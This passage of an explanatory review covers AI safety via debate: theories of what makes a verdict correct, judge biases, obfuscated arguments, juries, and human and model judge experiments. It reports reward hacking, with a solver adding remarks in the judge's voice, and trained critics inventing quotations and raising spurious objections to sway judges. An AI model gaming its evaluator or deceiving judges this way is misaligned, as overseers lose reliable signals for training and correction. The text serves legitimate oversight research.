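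They also had trouble with a question about slinkies, the coiled spring toys. Videos showed clearly how a slinky behaves, but nobody on the team could find a compelling explanation of why, and they didn't expect debate to work on such questions. This is an example of the evidential reading, because they knew the correct answer but had no argument that could have persuaded a judge of it.

### The output of a computation that consults people

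*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) defines the correct answer as whatever a set of instructions M would output if someone carried out every step. The instructions may be in ordinary language. Some steps are mechanical, such as adding two numbers. Others consult the human oracle H, which stands for human judgment and answers small questions without explaining how. The correct answer, written M(H), therefore no longer depends on which side the judge finds convincing.

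Their motivating example is an AI system that drafts a long contract, in which a single misplaced comma can cost millions. They say that every passage must be correct, "where correctness is defined by human judgement". For contracts, at least, this is close to a constitutive reading. But correctness here depends on many small judgments about particular passages, and no human has to say who won the argument about the contract as a whole.

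In the simplest version of the debate, Alice writes out every step of M, and the judge again checks only the one step that Bob disputes, which decides the debate. If that step calls for human judgment, the judge asks a real person. The number of questions to real people stays the same however long M is. An honest debater needs only slightly more computation than it would take to carry out M, and still wins against an opponent with unlimited computing power. "Doubly efficient" means that both the honest debater and the judge do only modest work. The 2018 theorem let the honest debater use unlimited computation. Competition between debaters is essential because the classic theorems that let a single untrusted system prove its answers to a weak checker fail when the computation consults a black box.

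Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a researcher who asks whether caffeine helps college students learn. Under M, the system searches for studies, excludes those with clear flaws, keeps only randomised trials that measured final exam results after at least six weeks, and combines the results statistically. Whether a study is clearly flawed is a judgment on which people may disagree, so Alice states the probability that a person would call it flawed, say 3/4. If Bob disputes this, a sample of people judge the study, and Alice wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to 3/4.

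When H varies in this way, M's output does too. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count the answer as yes if M outputs yes more than two-thirds of the time and as no if it outputs yes less than one-third of the time. If the frequency falls in between, the question has no correct answer under this definition. In this version the honest debater wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate makes the result more reliable. The number of human judgments needed also depends on how sensitive M is to small changes in people's responses. An average over a large population barely changes if a few people answer differently, but whether an odd number of them said yes can change with a single answer.

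M(H) has a value before anyone debates, so it doesn't depend on who speaks last or which photograph is more alarming. If a weak debater misses a false step and the other side wins with an answer that differs from M(H), the verdict is wrong. The verdict is therefore evidence of M(H), even if M(H) defines the correct answer.

HCH with a depth limit is one possible choice of M, since it is a fixed procedure for asking people small questions. Hugh's tree of ten levels needs over a billion human answers, but a debate about its output would need only a few from real people, with the debaters predicting the rest. On this view, HCH specifies the answer and debate is used to check it. However, Hugh's tree would still miss the depot, and no debater could win by pointing out the omission if Alice had followed M correctly.

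### Who chooses M?

Suppose the caffeine trials lasting at least six weeks found no benefit, but two-week trials did. With the researcher's M, the answer is no. If she changes "six weeks" to "two weeks", the answer is yes. Each set of instructions gives an exact answer, which an honest debater can defend perfectly. But the debate about M(H) doesn't show which set answers her question of whether caffeine helps students learn. She has to argue for the six-week rule separately, perhaps by pointing out that a brief improvement may not last until the exam.

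Brown-Cohen and colleagues also consider a version in which the system proposes the plan. Alice writes the plan and a justification for each step, and M requires her to check that every justification is clearly correct before she carries out the plan. Bob can then attack the six-week rule itself. But under their formal definition, a yes answer is correct if at least one proposal would pass all the checks. If people find both cut-offs reasonable, a two-week plan can establish that caffeine helps and a six-week plan can establish that it doesn't. Both statements would be correct unless whoever writes M makes it compare competing plans, which requires choosing how to compare them.

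The method also requires an argument that people could in principle check step by step, however long it took. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this requirement as a key limitation. The theorem also doesn't show that M(H) is true, because M may consult a person who wrongly believes, for example, that 15 is prime.

One could also choose M by debate, so that the right M is the one a judge would endorse after hearing the best arguments about methods. This again defines the correct answer as the ideal verdict, but for the question of which method to use. That question may be easier, because people can test a method for reviewing medical trials on cases where they already know the answer. Ruth has no such cases for career decisions. One M might start with what she owes her father, and another with what the refugees need. If the order affects her replies, choosing between them is part of the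 decision she wanted help with.

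## When the ideal verdict would match the truth

A debate can end in a false answer for two reasons. The ideal verdict may itself be false, as it is for the judge who can't be persuaded that 15 isn't prime. Or the ideal verdict may be true but the debaters can't establish it, as when neither of them can find the one black swan in the world. Stronger debaters would find the swan, but they still couldn't convince the judge that 15 isn't prime, and they might discover other mistaken beliefs of hers to exploit.

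The two errors can also cancel out. If the most persuasive case for a false answer is hard to find, mediocre debaters will miss it and the true answer will win, even though the ideal verdict is false. Irving and Askell therefore warn in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* against testing debate with debaters picked at random. Honest debaters might win such a test even if more practised debaters would learn to lie successfully.

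Irving draws a similar distinction in an online comment. He describes debate as a shortcut for evaluating a large computation, such as M(H). Safety then depends on whether every slightly altered version of the full computation would be safe, and on whether training by debate leads to one of those versions. If people are systematically biased, the full computation can itself give the wrong answer, and a debate that evaluated it perfectly would give the same wrong answer.

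### Judges who discount the truth

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. The argument "all birds lay eggs, and robins lay eggs, so robins are birds" is invalid, but people are more likely to notice this if it is about platypuses, because they know that platypuses aren't birds. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Deans-Browne and Singmann, who found that how good everyday arguments seemed to people depended more on their prior beliefs than on the arguments' actual quality.

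Belief bias helps whichever debater the judge already agrees with. The other debater can point out the bias, but whether that works depends on the judge. Irving and Askell discuss an experiment in which employers replied at different rates to CVs that were identical except for whether the applicant's name sounded white or African American. If two debaters argued over such a CV, an objection based on the name might sound obviously racist, and at least some judges would set their bias aside. But a judge who enjoys having a prejudice confirmed would reward debaters for confirming it.

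Based on cases like these, Irving and Askell conjecture that debate removes a judge's biases and strengthens their reasoning if their ability is above some threshold, and otherwise makes their biases and weaknesses worse.

A small calculation shows how such a threshold could arise. Suppose that each round brings out evidence of strength 4 for the true answer and strength 3 for a false one, on the log-odds scale, where independent pieces of evidence add up. The judge starts at even odds but gives arguments for the truth only a fraction w of their proper weight. After n rounds, the log-odds of the true answer are n(4w − 3), so the threshold is w = 0.75. A judge with w = 0.8 is 55% confident of the truth after one round and 88% confident after ten. With w = 0.7, the judge's confidence falls from 45% after one round to 12% after ten.

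A judge who merely starts with the wrong belief is easier to help. If the judge with w = 0.8 began at log-odds of −3 (a probability of about 5%), she would still favour the truth after sixteen rounds.

The threshold in this calculation also depends on the question. If the evidence for the truth had strength 6 instead of 4, the threshold would be 0.5 and both judges would end up right. Irving and Askell call their conjecture "only intuition" and say the threshold may vary so much that even strong judges fail on many questions. The threshold may also depend on the debate's rules. In one experiment in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a deliberately weakened AI judge became nearly as accurate as the standard judge once the answering debater could reply to its critic. The standard judge's debates had not included this reply.

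### A rational judge who reaches the wrong answer

A judge can also reason perfectly and still end up wrong. In the feature debates of Kovařík and Carey, every statement is true and the judge updates by the rules of probability, but optimal play sometimes leads to a false answer.

Suppose that a tank is safe only if all ten of its seals are sound, and that they all are. The judge thinks each seal is as likely to be faulty as not, so she initially puts the chance that the tank is safe at 1 in 1,024. Each debater may reveal five facts. The debater who argues that the tank is safe shows her five sound seals, and the other reveals only irrelevant facts, such as the color of the paint. Five seals remain unknown, so the judge now puts the chance that the tank is safe at (1/2)⁵, or about 3%. Both debaters can foresee this, so the optimal answer to "How likely is it that the tank is safe?" is 3%,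 although the true answer is 100%. The optimal answer would be 25% with eight facts each, 50% with nine, and 100% with ten.

Kovařík and Carey prove a general version of this. If the answer depends on no more features than one debater can reveal, only the true answer is optimal, because either debater can show the judge every relevant feature. If it depends on even one more feature, the error can be as large as the scale allows. In their proof, each feature has a score between 0 and 1, and all the relevant scores have to be perfect. The judge considers this so unlikely that her estimate stays at zero until she has seen them all.

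A dishonest debater can also waste the honest one's turns. Suppose each side now has twelve turns, which is more than enough to show ten seals. The dishonest debater says that the manufacturer recalled one of the tank's valves, and the honest debater has to use a turn to show that the owner replaced it. Three such distractions leave only nine turns for the seals, and the judge ends at about 50%.

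The judge in the tank example calculates the probabilities correctly but ignores why the debaters chose to reveal what they did. An opponent who knew of a faulty seal would have shown it instead of talking about paint. A judge who noticed this would conclude that the seals are probably all sound. The rules can build in the same inference by having one debater claim that all ten seals are sound, with the other losing unless it can name a faulty one. Kovařík and Carey think that general claims which an opponent can try to refute are probably critical to the success of debate, but they leave them out of their simplified model. The tank example is therefore an objection to debates that only reveal facts one at a time, and a weaker objection to the kind that Irving and colleagues proposed, in which exposing a single flaw can win.

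Even without general claims, debate does well when no single detail matters much. Kovařík and Carey consider questions on which each feature can affect the answer only half as much as the one before it. Each statement reveals one binary digit of a feature, so the judge learns the feature's rough size before its exact value. If the answer can vary by at most L overall, the error after N rounds is at most L/2^√N, with √N rounded down. For L = 1, this limit is about 6% after 16 rounds and less than 0.1% after 100. The tank question is different because any one of the ten seals can change the answer completely.

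### Mistakes that debaters can steer towards

In the theory of debate, the judge often only has to answer small questions. Suppose people answer 99% of these correctly. This could mean that they have a 1% chance of error on any question, perhaps through inattention. A debater then gains nothing by choosing one question over another, and a majority vote of three people reduces the error rate to about 0.03%.

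It could also mean that everyone always gets the same 1% of questions wrong, such as those that invite a common fallacy about probability. Asking more people then doesn't help, because they all give the same wrong answer. A debater who knows about the fallacy can steer the argument to a question that depends on it, which people will always get wrong.

To allow for errors of this second sort, one can assume that the human oracle's answer H(x) is wrong with probability at most ε when the question x is drawn at random from a distribution μ, without assuming that anyone knows which answers are wrong. The assumption means little until someone specifies μ. If μ is the distribution of questions people ordinarily face, people could be right about 99% of them and still be wrong about nearly all of the very strange questions to which trained debaters may lead the judge. If μ is instead the distribution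 of questions that trained debaters put to people, researchers can record the questions, but they would still need to know how often people answer them correctly, and the questions may change as the debaters learn new tactics.

The rules of debate can allow for some such errors. Alice argues for a claim and Bob argues against it. At the start, Bob commits to a rule that marks questions making up at most a fraction ε of μ as unreliable. Whenever the debate reaches a marked question, Bob may replace people's answer with any answer he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power and play optimally, Alice wins exactly when she has an argument that survives errors on any such fraction of questions. Bob's rule would be far too long to write down, but a frozen copy of Bob could apply it to one question at a time. The judge could test the copy on a sample of questions from μ to check that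 it doesn't mark too many.

Suppose Alice claims that most of a hundred medical trials favour a treatment, and people judge each trial. If μ is uniform over these hundred judgments and ε is 5%, Bob can reverse five of them. If the trials favour the treatment by 60 to 40, he can only reduce this to 55 to 45, and Alice wins. If they favour it by 53 to 47, he can change this to 48 to 52, and she loses even if people judged every trial correctly. The rule therefore prevents some false verdicts but also some true ones. If her argument needed all hundred judgments to support it, Bob could defeat it by reversing one.

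The drawback can be much greater for narrow questions. If μ covers everything people are ever asked, the questions that bear on this one treatment might make up far less than 5% of it. Bob could then mark every one of them, and Alice could prove nothing about the treatment. A narrower μ avoids this but makes it less safe to assume that errors are rare, because people may be wrong about most things in a narrow field.

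It is also not obvious how to choose ε when nobody knows the right answers. One way is to give a sample of the questions to teams of experts with plenty of time and see how often they disagree with the ordinary judges. Another is to raise ε until debate stops producing useful results, then lower it slightly. This finds the largest ε at which debate is still useful, but that may be smaller than the rate at which people are wrong.

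### Three judges instead of one

In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list biased and context-sensitive judgment among five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI systems. Carro and colleagues report that Voudouris and co-workers also showed in 2026 that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and argued that diverse juries may reduce this risk.

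A debater who exploits one juror's blind spot still has to win over other jurors. Suppose that each of three jurors falls for 5% of misleading arguments. If their blind spots are unrelated, only about 0.7% of misleading arguments fool two or more of them. If they all have the same blind spot, 5% do. A diverse jury therefore helps a lot against a debater with limited time to search for a misleading argument. It helps less with the ideal verdict, because an optimal debater needs only one argument that fools two jurors and will find it if it exists.

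Majority voting also has a threshold of its own. The Condorcet jury theorem, as *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (2026) presents it, concerns jurors of equal ability who choose between two options by majority vote and are more likely to be right than wrong. If they also err independently, a large enough jury is almost certain to be right. With three jurors who are each right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

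p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

The first term is the chance that all three jurors are right, and the second is the chance that exactly two are. If p is 0.6, the probability that the majority is right is 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648. If p is 0.4, it is 0.064 + 0.288 = 0.352. With 101 jurors, these probabilities become about 98% and 2%. Adding jurors makes the majority more likely to be right when p is above one half and less likely when p is below it.

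In a debate, p has to be the juror's accuracy after hearing the most misleading argument a debater can find. A juror may be right in 90% of ordinary debates but only 40% of those in which a debater uses that argument. Adding jurors because of the 90% figure would then make a false verdict more likely.

Real jurors don't err independently either, since they may have read the same textbooks or grown up with the same prejudices. Carro and colleagues gave most members of panels of identical AI judges the same false belief, and found that majority voting preserved the error and larger panels did not help. Their debaters defended assigned statements, so debaters who were free to look for a panel's weak points might have caused more errors.

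### Flaws that nobody can find

Even a judge who answers every small question correctly can reach the wrong verdict if the honest debater can't find the question that would expose the lie.

Alice argues that a dam is safe and supports this with a thousand calculations, all of which have to be right. She has altered one at random and kept no record of which. Each calculation takes an hour to check, and Bob has ten hours. He knows the dam is unsafe, perhaps because others of the same design have failed, but he has only a 1% chance of finding the error. Whichever calculation he disputes will probably be correct, and the judge will side with Alice.

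Alice's case is an obfuscated argument. Bob can tell the judge that it must contain a mistake, but a dishonest Bob could say the same about a thousand correct calculations. If the judge accepts this complaint, no long argument can win, even a sound one, but if she rejects it, Alice can win with a flawed argument. As *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* recounts, Beth Barnes pointed out in 2020 that the debate protocols of the time would fail in this way if the debaters were equally powerful but had limited computing power.

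The PSPACE theorem avoids this difficulty because a Bob with unlimited computing power would check all thousand calculations and show the judge the false one. The ideal verdict is therefore that the dam is unsafe, but the actual debate ends with the judge believing it is safe.

### Arguments that survive a few mistakes

Bob has an easier task in prover-estimator debate, a protocol from 2025. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into parts, and Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each part is true, so he doesn't have to know which one is false. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* says the protocol avoids obfuscated arguments on questions with a stable decomposition, meaning one where small errors about the parts don't overturn the answer to the whole.

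The newer paper's own protocol is simpler and covers the same class of questions, but its guarantee holds for each one individually:

1. Alice states an answer, splits the question into sub-claims and says which of them are true. A rule that everyone accepts in advance, such as a majority vote, must lead from these to her answer.
2. If her answer would change too easily when some of the sub-claims turned out differently, Bob shows this and she loses.
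3. Otherwise Bob picks one sub-claim at random, with probabilities that depend on the rule, and Alice defends it in the same way.
4. After d levels, a person judges the sub-claim that is left. Alice wins if her answer to it matches the person's.

The paper's example is a social scientist's modelling assumption, which counts as justified if most published papers in the field are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 meet this condition. If the assumption is unjustified, at most 49 do, so Alice is wrong about at least 17. Bob picks one of the 66 at random and has at least a 26% chance of finding one she is wrong about, even though he knows nothing about the papers. If she had claimed only 50, one false claim could change the result, and his chance could be as low as 2%. The protocol therefore makes her lose if she relies on such a narrow margin.

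Fractional block sensitivity, ρ, measures how narrow the margin is. Each sub-claim gets a weight of zero or more, and any set of sub-claims whose reversal would change Alice's answer must have a total weight of at least 1. Then ρ is the smallest possible total weight of all the sub-claims. When Alice claims 66 papers out of 99, each of the 66 needs a weight of 1/17, so ρ is about 3.9. When she claims 50, each needs a weight of 1, so ρ is 50. If her answer required all 99, ρ would be 99.

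Bob picks each sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's answer is false, correcting all her false sub-claims would change it, so those sub-claims together weigh at least 1. Bob therefore picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. Over d levels, he catches her with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. For ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 1/64, and in 200 repetitions he would catch her at least once with a probability of about 96%. An honest Alice who can answer every sub-claim correctly wins all 200. Checking the whole argument would mean judging 99³ final sub-claims, or nearly a million.

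As with M(H), a "correct" answer here depends on people's answers to the final sub-claims, which may be wrong.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* also proves that no protocol can do much better on the same decomposition if human judgment is a black box that only answers questions. If Bob and the judge together ask m questions, there is always a small set of final sub-claims that they rarely ask about but whose reversal would change the answer to the main question. Reversing them changes the probability that Alice's answer is accepted by at most m/ρᵈ. To be right at least 90% of the time however people would answer, Bob and the judge must ask at least 0.8ρᵈ questions. For three levels, that is 52 questions if ρ is 4 at every level and 100,000 if ρ is 50. The bound holds even if Bob is honest and can see the entire argument, though it assumes that the final sub-claims are all different questions.

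Better protocols might therefore have to look inside the box, as some classic methods for checking a computation do. The paper describes this as implausible for people, because someone would more or less have to "read the code" of human judgment. It leaves open whether a protocol could instead use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice.

The paper defends its restriction on the grounds that an argument deserves suspicion if it relies on imprecise human judgments at every step and fails if any of them is wrong. This is reasonable for a claim about what most papers support, but some true claims can't have a wide margin for error. "None of this contract's 99 clauses contains a mistake" is false if even one clause does, so an honest Alice who checks the clauses one by one can't defend it under a limit of ρ = 4. The allowance for human error in the hundred medical trials has the same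 weakness. Both protocols protect verdicts supported by more evidence than they need, but don't help much with claims that depend on every step.

Even when the verdict is correct, the debate can also affect what the judge believes about other questions. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) show in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater with several winning arguments can choose the one that also gives the judge information about an unrelated question.

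### Conditions for a true verdict

On a question that has a true answer, the ideal verdict is that answer if these conditions hold:

- The judge understands the concepts that the decisive arguments use, and can check at least some of the facts.
- The debate is long enough to bring out everything that could change the answer, or its rules force a debater who disputes a general claim to produce a counterexample.
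- On this particular question, the judge gives sound arguments enough weight to outweigh the most misleading ones that an optimal debater could find.
- The small questions that people get wrong are too few to overturn the answer, even when a debater steers towards them. With a jury, this applies to the errors that most of its members share.

Real debaters reach the ideal verdict if two further conditions hold:

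- A debater with limited time and computing power has a realistic chance of exposing a false answer, either because it knows where the flaw is or because a false answer would need many false steps.
- Training has produced debaters that take that chance when they have it.

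## What experiments with judges have found

Experiments with judges can test only the evidential reading, because they compare verdicts with answers the experimenters already know. None of the debaters in these experiments plays optimally.

In most experiments, the experimenter assigns one debater a true answer and the other a false one. The share of judges who pick the true answer is a rough estimate of v(a, b), the probability in the definition of the ideal verdict.

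The judges also must not know the answer in advance. Some experimenters let the debaters read a text that the judge can't see. Others choose topics that few people know about, or use a weaker language model as the judge.

Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI adviser argues for one answer and the judge questions the adviser before deciding. The experimenter normally assigns the adviser the right answer half the time, so a judge who always trusts the adviser scores 50%. Carro and colleagues use consultancy to imitate ordinary training from human feedback, in which a person rates an answer and no opponent points out its flaws.

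In the first experiments, short debates about a text did not make judges more accurate. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) found that debate worked better than consultancy when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. This was true with skilled human debaters but not with GPT-4. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) used language models as debaters in the same kind of setting, and judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) also tested debates without a hidden text. According to Carro and colleagues, those debates gave little benefit over letting the judge answer alone, and sometimes lowered accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as them.

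### People as judges

In an experiment without hidden text, published in October 2026, Carro and colleagues asked each of 507 people to choose between two statements about one of ten scientific or technological developments that few people know well. One pair concerned American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. The true statement was that the policy restricted an existing market, and the false one was that it concentrated on exploratory research. About half the participants held a false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed, which made the false statement more attractive to them. Two copies of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 then debated, each defending one statement in three turns of at most 100 words.

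The share of judges who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With a consultant instead of a debate, the share fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could easily be due to chance, but the judges became more confident.

The 507 participants were split across five conditions, so each of these figures comes from roughly a hundred people. The debate group also started below the 50% expected from chance. Judges who guessed again after the debate would have moved the average towards 50%, so the arguments may not explain all of the gain. Another group, who read a debate and then discussed it together, rose from 52.0% to 63.0%, but this gain was not statistically significant once Carro and colleagues corrected for the number of tests they ran.

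Combining judges' verdicts improved accuracy more than discussion did. Carro and colleagues grouped individual judgments from the same experiment and counted each group's votes. A simple majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident judges raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. Discussion after the debate left accuracy almost unchanged, at 62.2%. The advantage of voting fits the earlier argument for juries, though these debaters were not trying to fool a whole jury.

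Judges were also right more often when they were confident. Of all the judgments people made after reading a debate, 61.3% were right. Among the roughly one quarter made with a stated confidence of at least 85 out of 100, 75% were right. A developer could therefore train only on confident verdicts, but this would mean discarding most judgments.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues asked 68 judges to evaluate claims about COVID-19, a subject on which people already had strong opinions. One claim was that homemade cloth masks filter less well than surgical ones. Half of the judges accepted the scientific consensus and half were sceptical of it. The debaters and consultants were copies of GPT-4o, which could cite reference sources, and the judges could question them. The table gives the percentage of correct judgments in 448 debates and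 448 consultancies.

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2 | 71.1 | 63.4 | 55.9 |
| Sceptical | 62.0 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 64.3 |
| All | 63.2 | 70.1 | 61.4 | 60.0 |

Debate helped both mainstream and sceptical judges by about seven points. Consultancy made the mainstream judges worse and the sceptical ones somewhat better, so debate had a clear lead over consultancy only among the mainstream judges. Much of that lead came from judges keeping right answers they already had. Mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates and in 22.9% of consultancies, where they heard only one side.

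The sceptical judges learned as much from debate as the others did, despite their belief bias. Irving and Askell conjecture that there is a threshold of ability above which debate corrects people's biases. If they are right, these judges seem to have been above it, at least on claims that published research could settle and with GPT-4o as the debater.

### An adviser who is usually right

A consultant who is wrong half the time is a weak baseline for debate, because real AI systems are right much more often and the people who check their answers know this. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) therefore gave people a system that was right on three out of four questions, and told them it was correct most of the time but not always.

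A 2025 preprint describes two experiments. In the first, 192 people each answered four questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of an artificial language. They gave an initial answer, questioned GPT-3.5 about it, and then answered again. Half first read an argument for each of the two possible answers, much like a debate with one statement on each side.

The participants' final answers were right 71% of the time. They would have reached 75% by accepting whatever the system answered when asked directly. Those who had read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, but the arguments had no significant effect on how much people improved. The arguments did help on the questions that the system got wrong, which are the ones where a supervisor is most useful. Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating.

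In the second experiment, 106 freelancers saw GPT-4's answers to 48 questions, then researched the questions online for about twenty minutes each. Half also received GPT-4's list of points to investigate. Those with the list were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%. After their research, both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when those answers were wrong.

Neither experiment was a full debate, and Recchia and colleagues say that their results reveal little about the promise of scalable oversight in general. The results do suggest a stricter test, in which debate should beat both a consultant who misleads the judge half the time and a policy of always believing a system that is usually right. However well that policy scores in a test, it is useless for training, because a judge who always agrees with the system rewards its mistakes as much as its correct answers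 and gives the system no incentive to correct them. Training requires judges who can tell wrong answers from right ones, and reading both arguments seemed to help them do that.

### Rhetoric that helps whoever uses it

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) kept the evidence the same and changed how one side argued. They used four detective stories with known solutions. One AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Each of 369 people read one debate and chose between the two suspects. In most of the debates, one side used one of four rhetorical devices: long-windedness, jargon, logical fallacies, or anchoring, which relies on people's tendency to stay close to whatever they heard first.

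The devices moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for individual devices ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant, because few people saw each device.

Liu and colleagues had first screened the debates by showing every version to six language models and keeping only those where at least one model moved towards the side with the device and none moved away. The result therefore doesn't show how much jargon matters in an ordinary argument. It may be a better guide to how much it matters with trained debaters, because training also selects for whatever sways the judge.

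Only one side used a device in each debate, whereas debaters trained by self-play would both learn to use them. Suppose judges would pick the culprit 55% of the time after a plain debate. If only the dishonest debater used a device of average effect, this would fall to about 46%. If only the honest one did, it would rise to about 64%. If both did, with equal effect, it would stay at 55%. The important question for the ideal verdict is whether such devices help a false case more than a true one. Liu and colleagues' main result doesn't answer this, because they estimated a single shift for both. The result does show that two debates over the same evidence can end differently because of how one side puts its case.

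Judges picked the culprit 63% of the time when his accuser spoke first and 41% when his accuser spoke second. Speaking order may not explain this gap, because the order was the same in every version of a given story. The culprit's accuser spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, and the first two mysteries may have been easier.

Two other findings suggest ways to help judges, though neither establishes a cause. Of the 88 people who correctly identified the side with the device, 48% agreed with that side, compared with 63% of other participants. But they answered that question after giving their verdict, and people may be more ready to see tricks in a case they have just rejected. People who explained their verdict by physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who relied on other things, such as motive. Telling judges to look at the physical evidence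 might help, or the people who did so may have been better at mysteries.

### Model judges and trained debaters

Since models would judge most debates in training, their performance as judges matters as much as that of people. Carro and colleagues had several models judge their debates. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% before the debate to 90.4% afterwards. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which could be chance, and that of the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, about what it would have scored by guessing. When Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false general belief, it was right 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% afterwards. It may have been following the instruction rather than failing to see how strong the arguments were.

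Panels of models did better when their members differed. After reading a debate, seven judges drawn from different models discussed it and improved from 58.3% to 64.3%, while seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 50.9% to 48.1%.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when the judge learns something new from it. Their model judges probably knew many of the facts already, and the human judges did not. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports a similar condition. According to the summary in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, debate between models not trained to debate helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. A critic that is no better will object to right answers about as often as the judge alone would have rejected them.

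Unlike the debaters above, those in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* learned from the judge's verdicts. One copy of a Gemini model solved hard mathematics problems and another copy criticised the solutions. A weaker model judged whether the final answer was right, and its verdicts determined the rewards. The researchers knew the answers but used them only to measure accuracy. For comparison, they trained a solver with the same judge and no critic.

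Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while accuracy fell. The solver had learned to add remarks to its solutions in the voice of the judge or of an imaginary critic, and by 30% of the way through training it did so about 90% of the time. It did not learn to do this when trained with a critic. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% for a solver trained directly on the right answers. The critic raised peak accuracy only slightly, but it also kept accuracy near that peak, which matters more because a developer who doesn't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

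The critic became less honest as the solver's answers improved. The researchers had instructed it to confirm correct solutions, but they rewarded it for convincing the judge that the solution was wrong, and late in training it rarely conceded that a solution was correct. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. Even so, the solver became more accurate than one trained with the weakened judge and no critic.

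Irving and colleagues had hoped that both debaters would tell the truth as convincingly as they could. In this experiment the solver moved toward this, but the critic did not, partly because it could win only by attacking. In the original game, both debaters may give the same answer. The result shows that training by debate can improve a system's answers even when many of the arguments are bad. Those bad arguments are a problem for anyone who wants to learn the reasons from the debate, though someone who wants only the final answer might accept them.

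In another test, the researchers rewarded the critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict, whether the solution was right or wrong. A critic trained only to classify solutions learned to do so well, but one that had to convince the judge improved slowly, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were erratic or hard to change. On these problems, learning to recognize the correct verdict was much easier than learning to convince the judge of it.

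Wells and colleagues (2026), in *Research update*, found more serious judge hacking in a similar experiment. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that their solver also became more accurate, but their critic learned to win with spurious objections, and the problem got worse during training. The Gemini researchers point out that Wells's team used a model that could solve most of the problems before training, and they think this led the team to handicap it by limiting how long it could reason. That may explain why the judge hacking was more serious, but nobody has yet tested the two set-ups side by side. Both teams used mathematics, where a critic can at least point to a wrong line.

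### When both sides are persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) report that AI systems out-persuade expert humans. This is a good reason to worry about a person who faces one such system alone, but it doesn't show which answer would win if two such systems argued against each other. Similarly, a chess program's wins against every grandmaster show that it is stronger than any human, but not whether White or Black has the advantage when it plays itself.

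Suppose the best case for the truth has strength t, the best case for a falsehood has strength f, and a debater's skill k multiplies the strength of its case. If both debaters are equally skilled, the judge's log-odds in favour of the truth are k(t − f). With t = 2 and f = 1.5, the judge is 62% confident of the truth when k is 1 and 92% confident when k is 5. If the strengths are swapped, the judge's confidence in the truth falls from 38% to 8%. More skill makes the judge more confident in the winning side, but the sign of t − f determines which side wins. An experiment that compares the persuasiveness of AI systems with that of people measures k but not t − f.

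To find the sign of t − f, one has to give both sides the same added skill. Khan and colleagues made both debaters more persuasive, and judges became more accurate. This is what one would expect if the added skill helped the truthful debater more than the false one (t > f) on those questions. The debaters had read the text that contained the answer, so the truthful one had good material to work with. Recchia and colleagues report that in the same study, stronger consultants made judges less accurate, because judges agreed with them more often whichever answer they defended.

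The consultancies run by Rahman and colleagues also suggest that the truth had an advantage. Consultants arguing for the right answer convinced 75% of the judges who had started with the wrong one, while consultants arguing for the wrong answer convinced 51% of the judges who had started with the right one. It is still a serious danger that false arguments persuaded judges this often. Part of the gap may exist because developers train the models that act as consultants to be truthful, so the models may not argue for falsehoods as well as they could.

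In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) asked four language models for their opinions on moral dilemmas and other contested questions. They kept 145 questions on which no model changed its opinion when the question was reworded. The models then debated one another with a weaker model as judge, arguing sometimes for their own opinion and sometimes against it. All four were more persuasive when they argued for their own opinion.

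Carro and colleagues take this as support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. It supports the claim only if the debaters' beliefs are true, because a debater who sincerely believes a falsehood would have the same advantage when arguing for it. None of these models had been trained to win debates, so the disadvantage of arguing against their own opinions may disappear with practice. When another model compared single arguments without knowing which were sincere, it even rated the insincere ones as clearer and more relevant.

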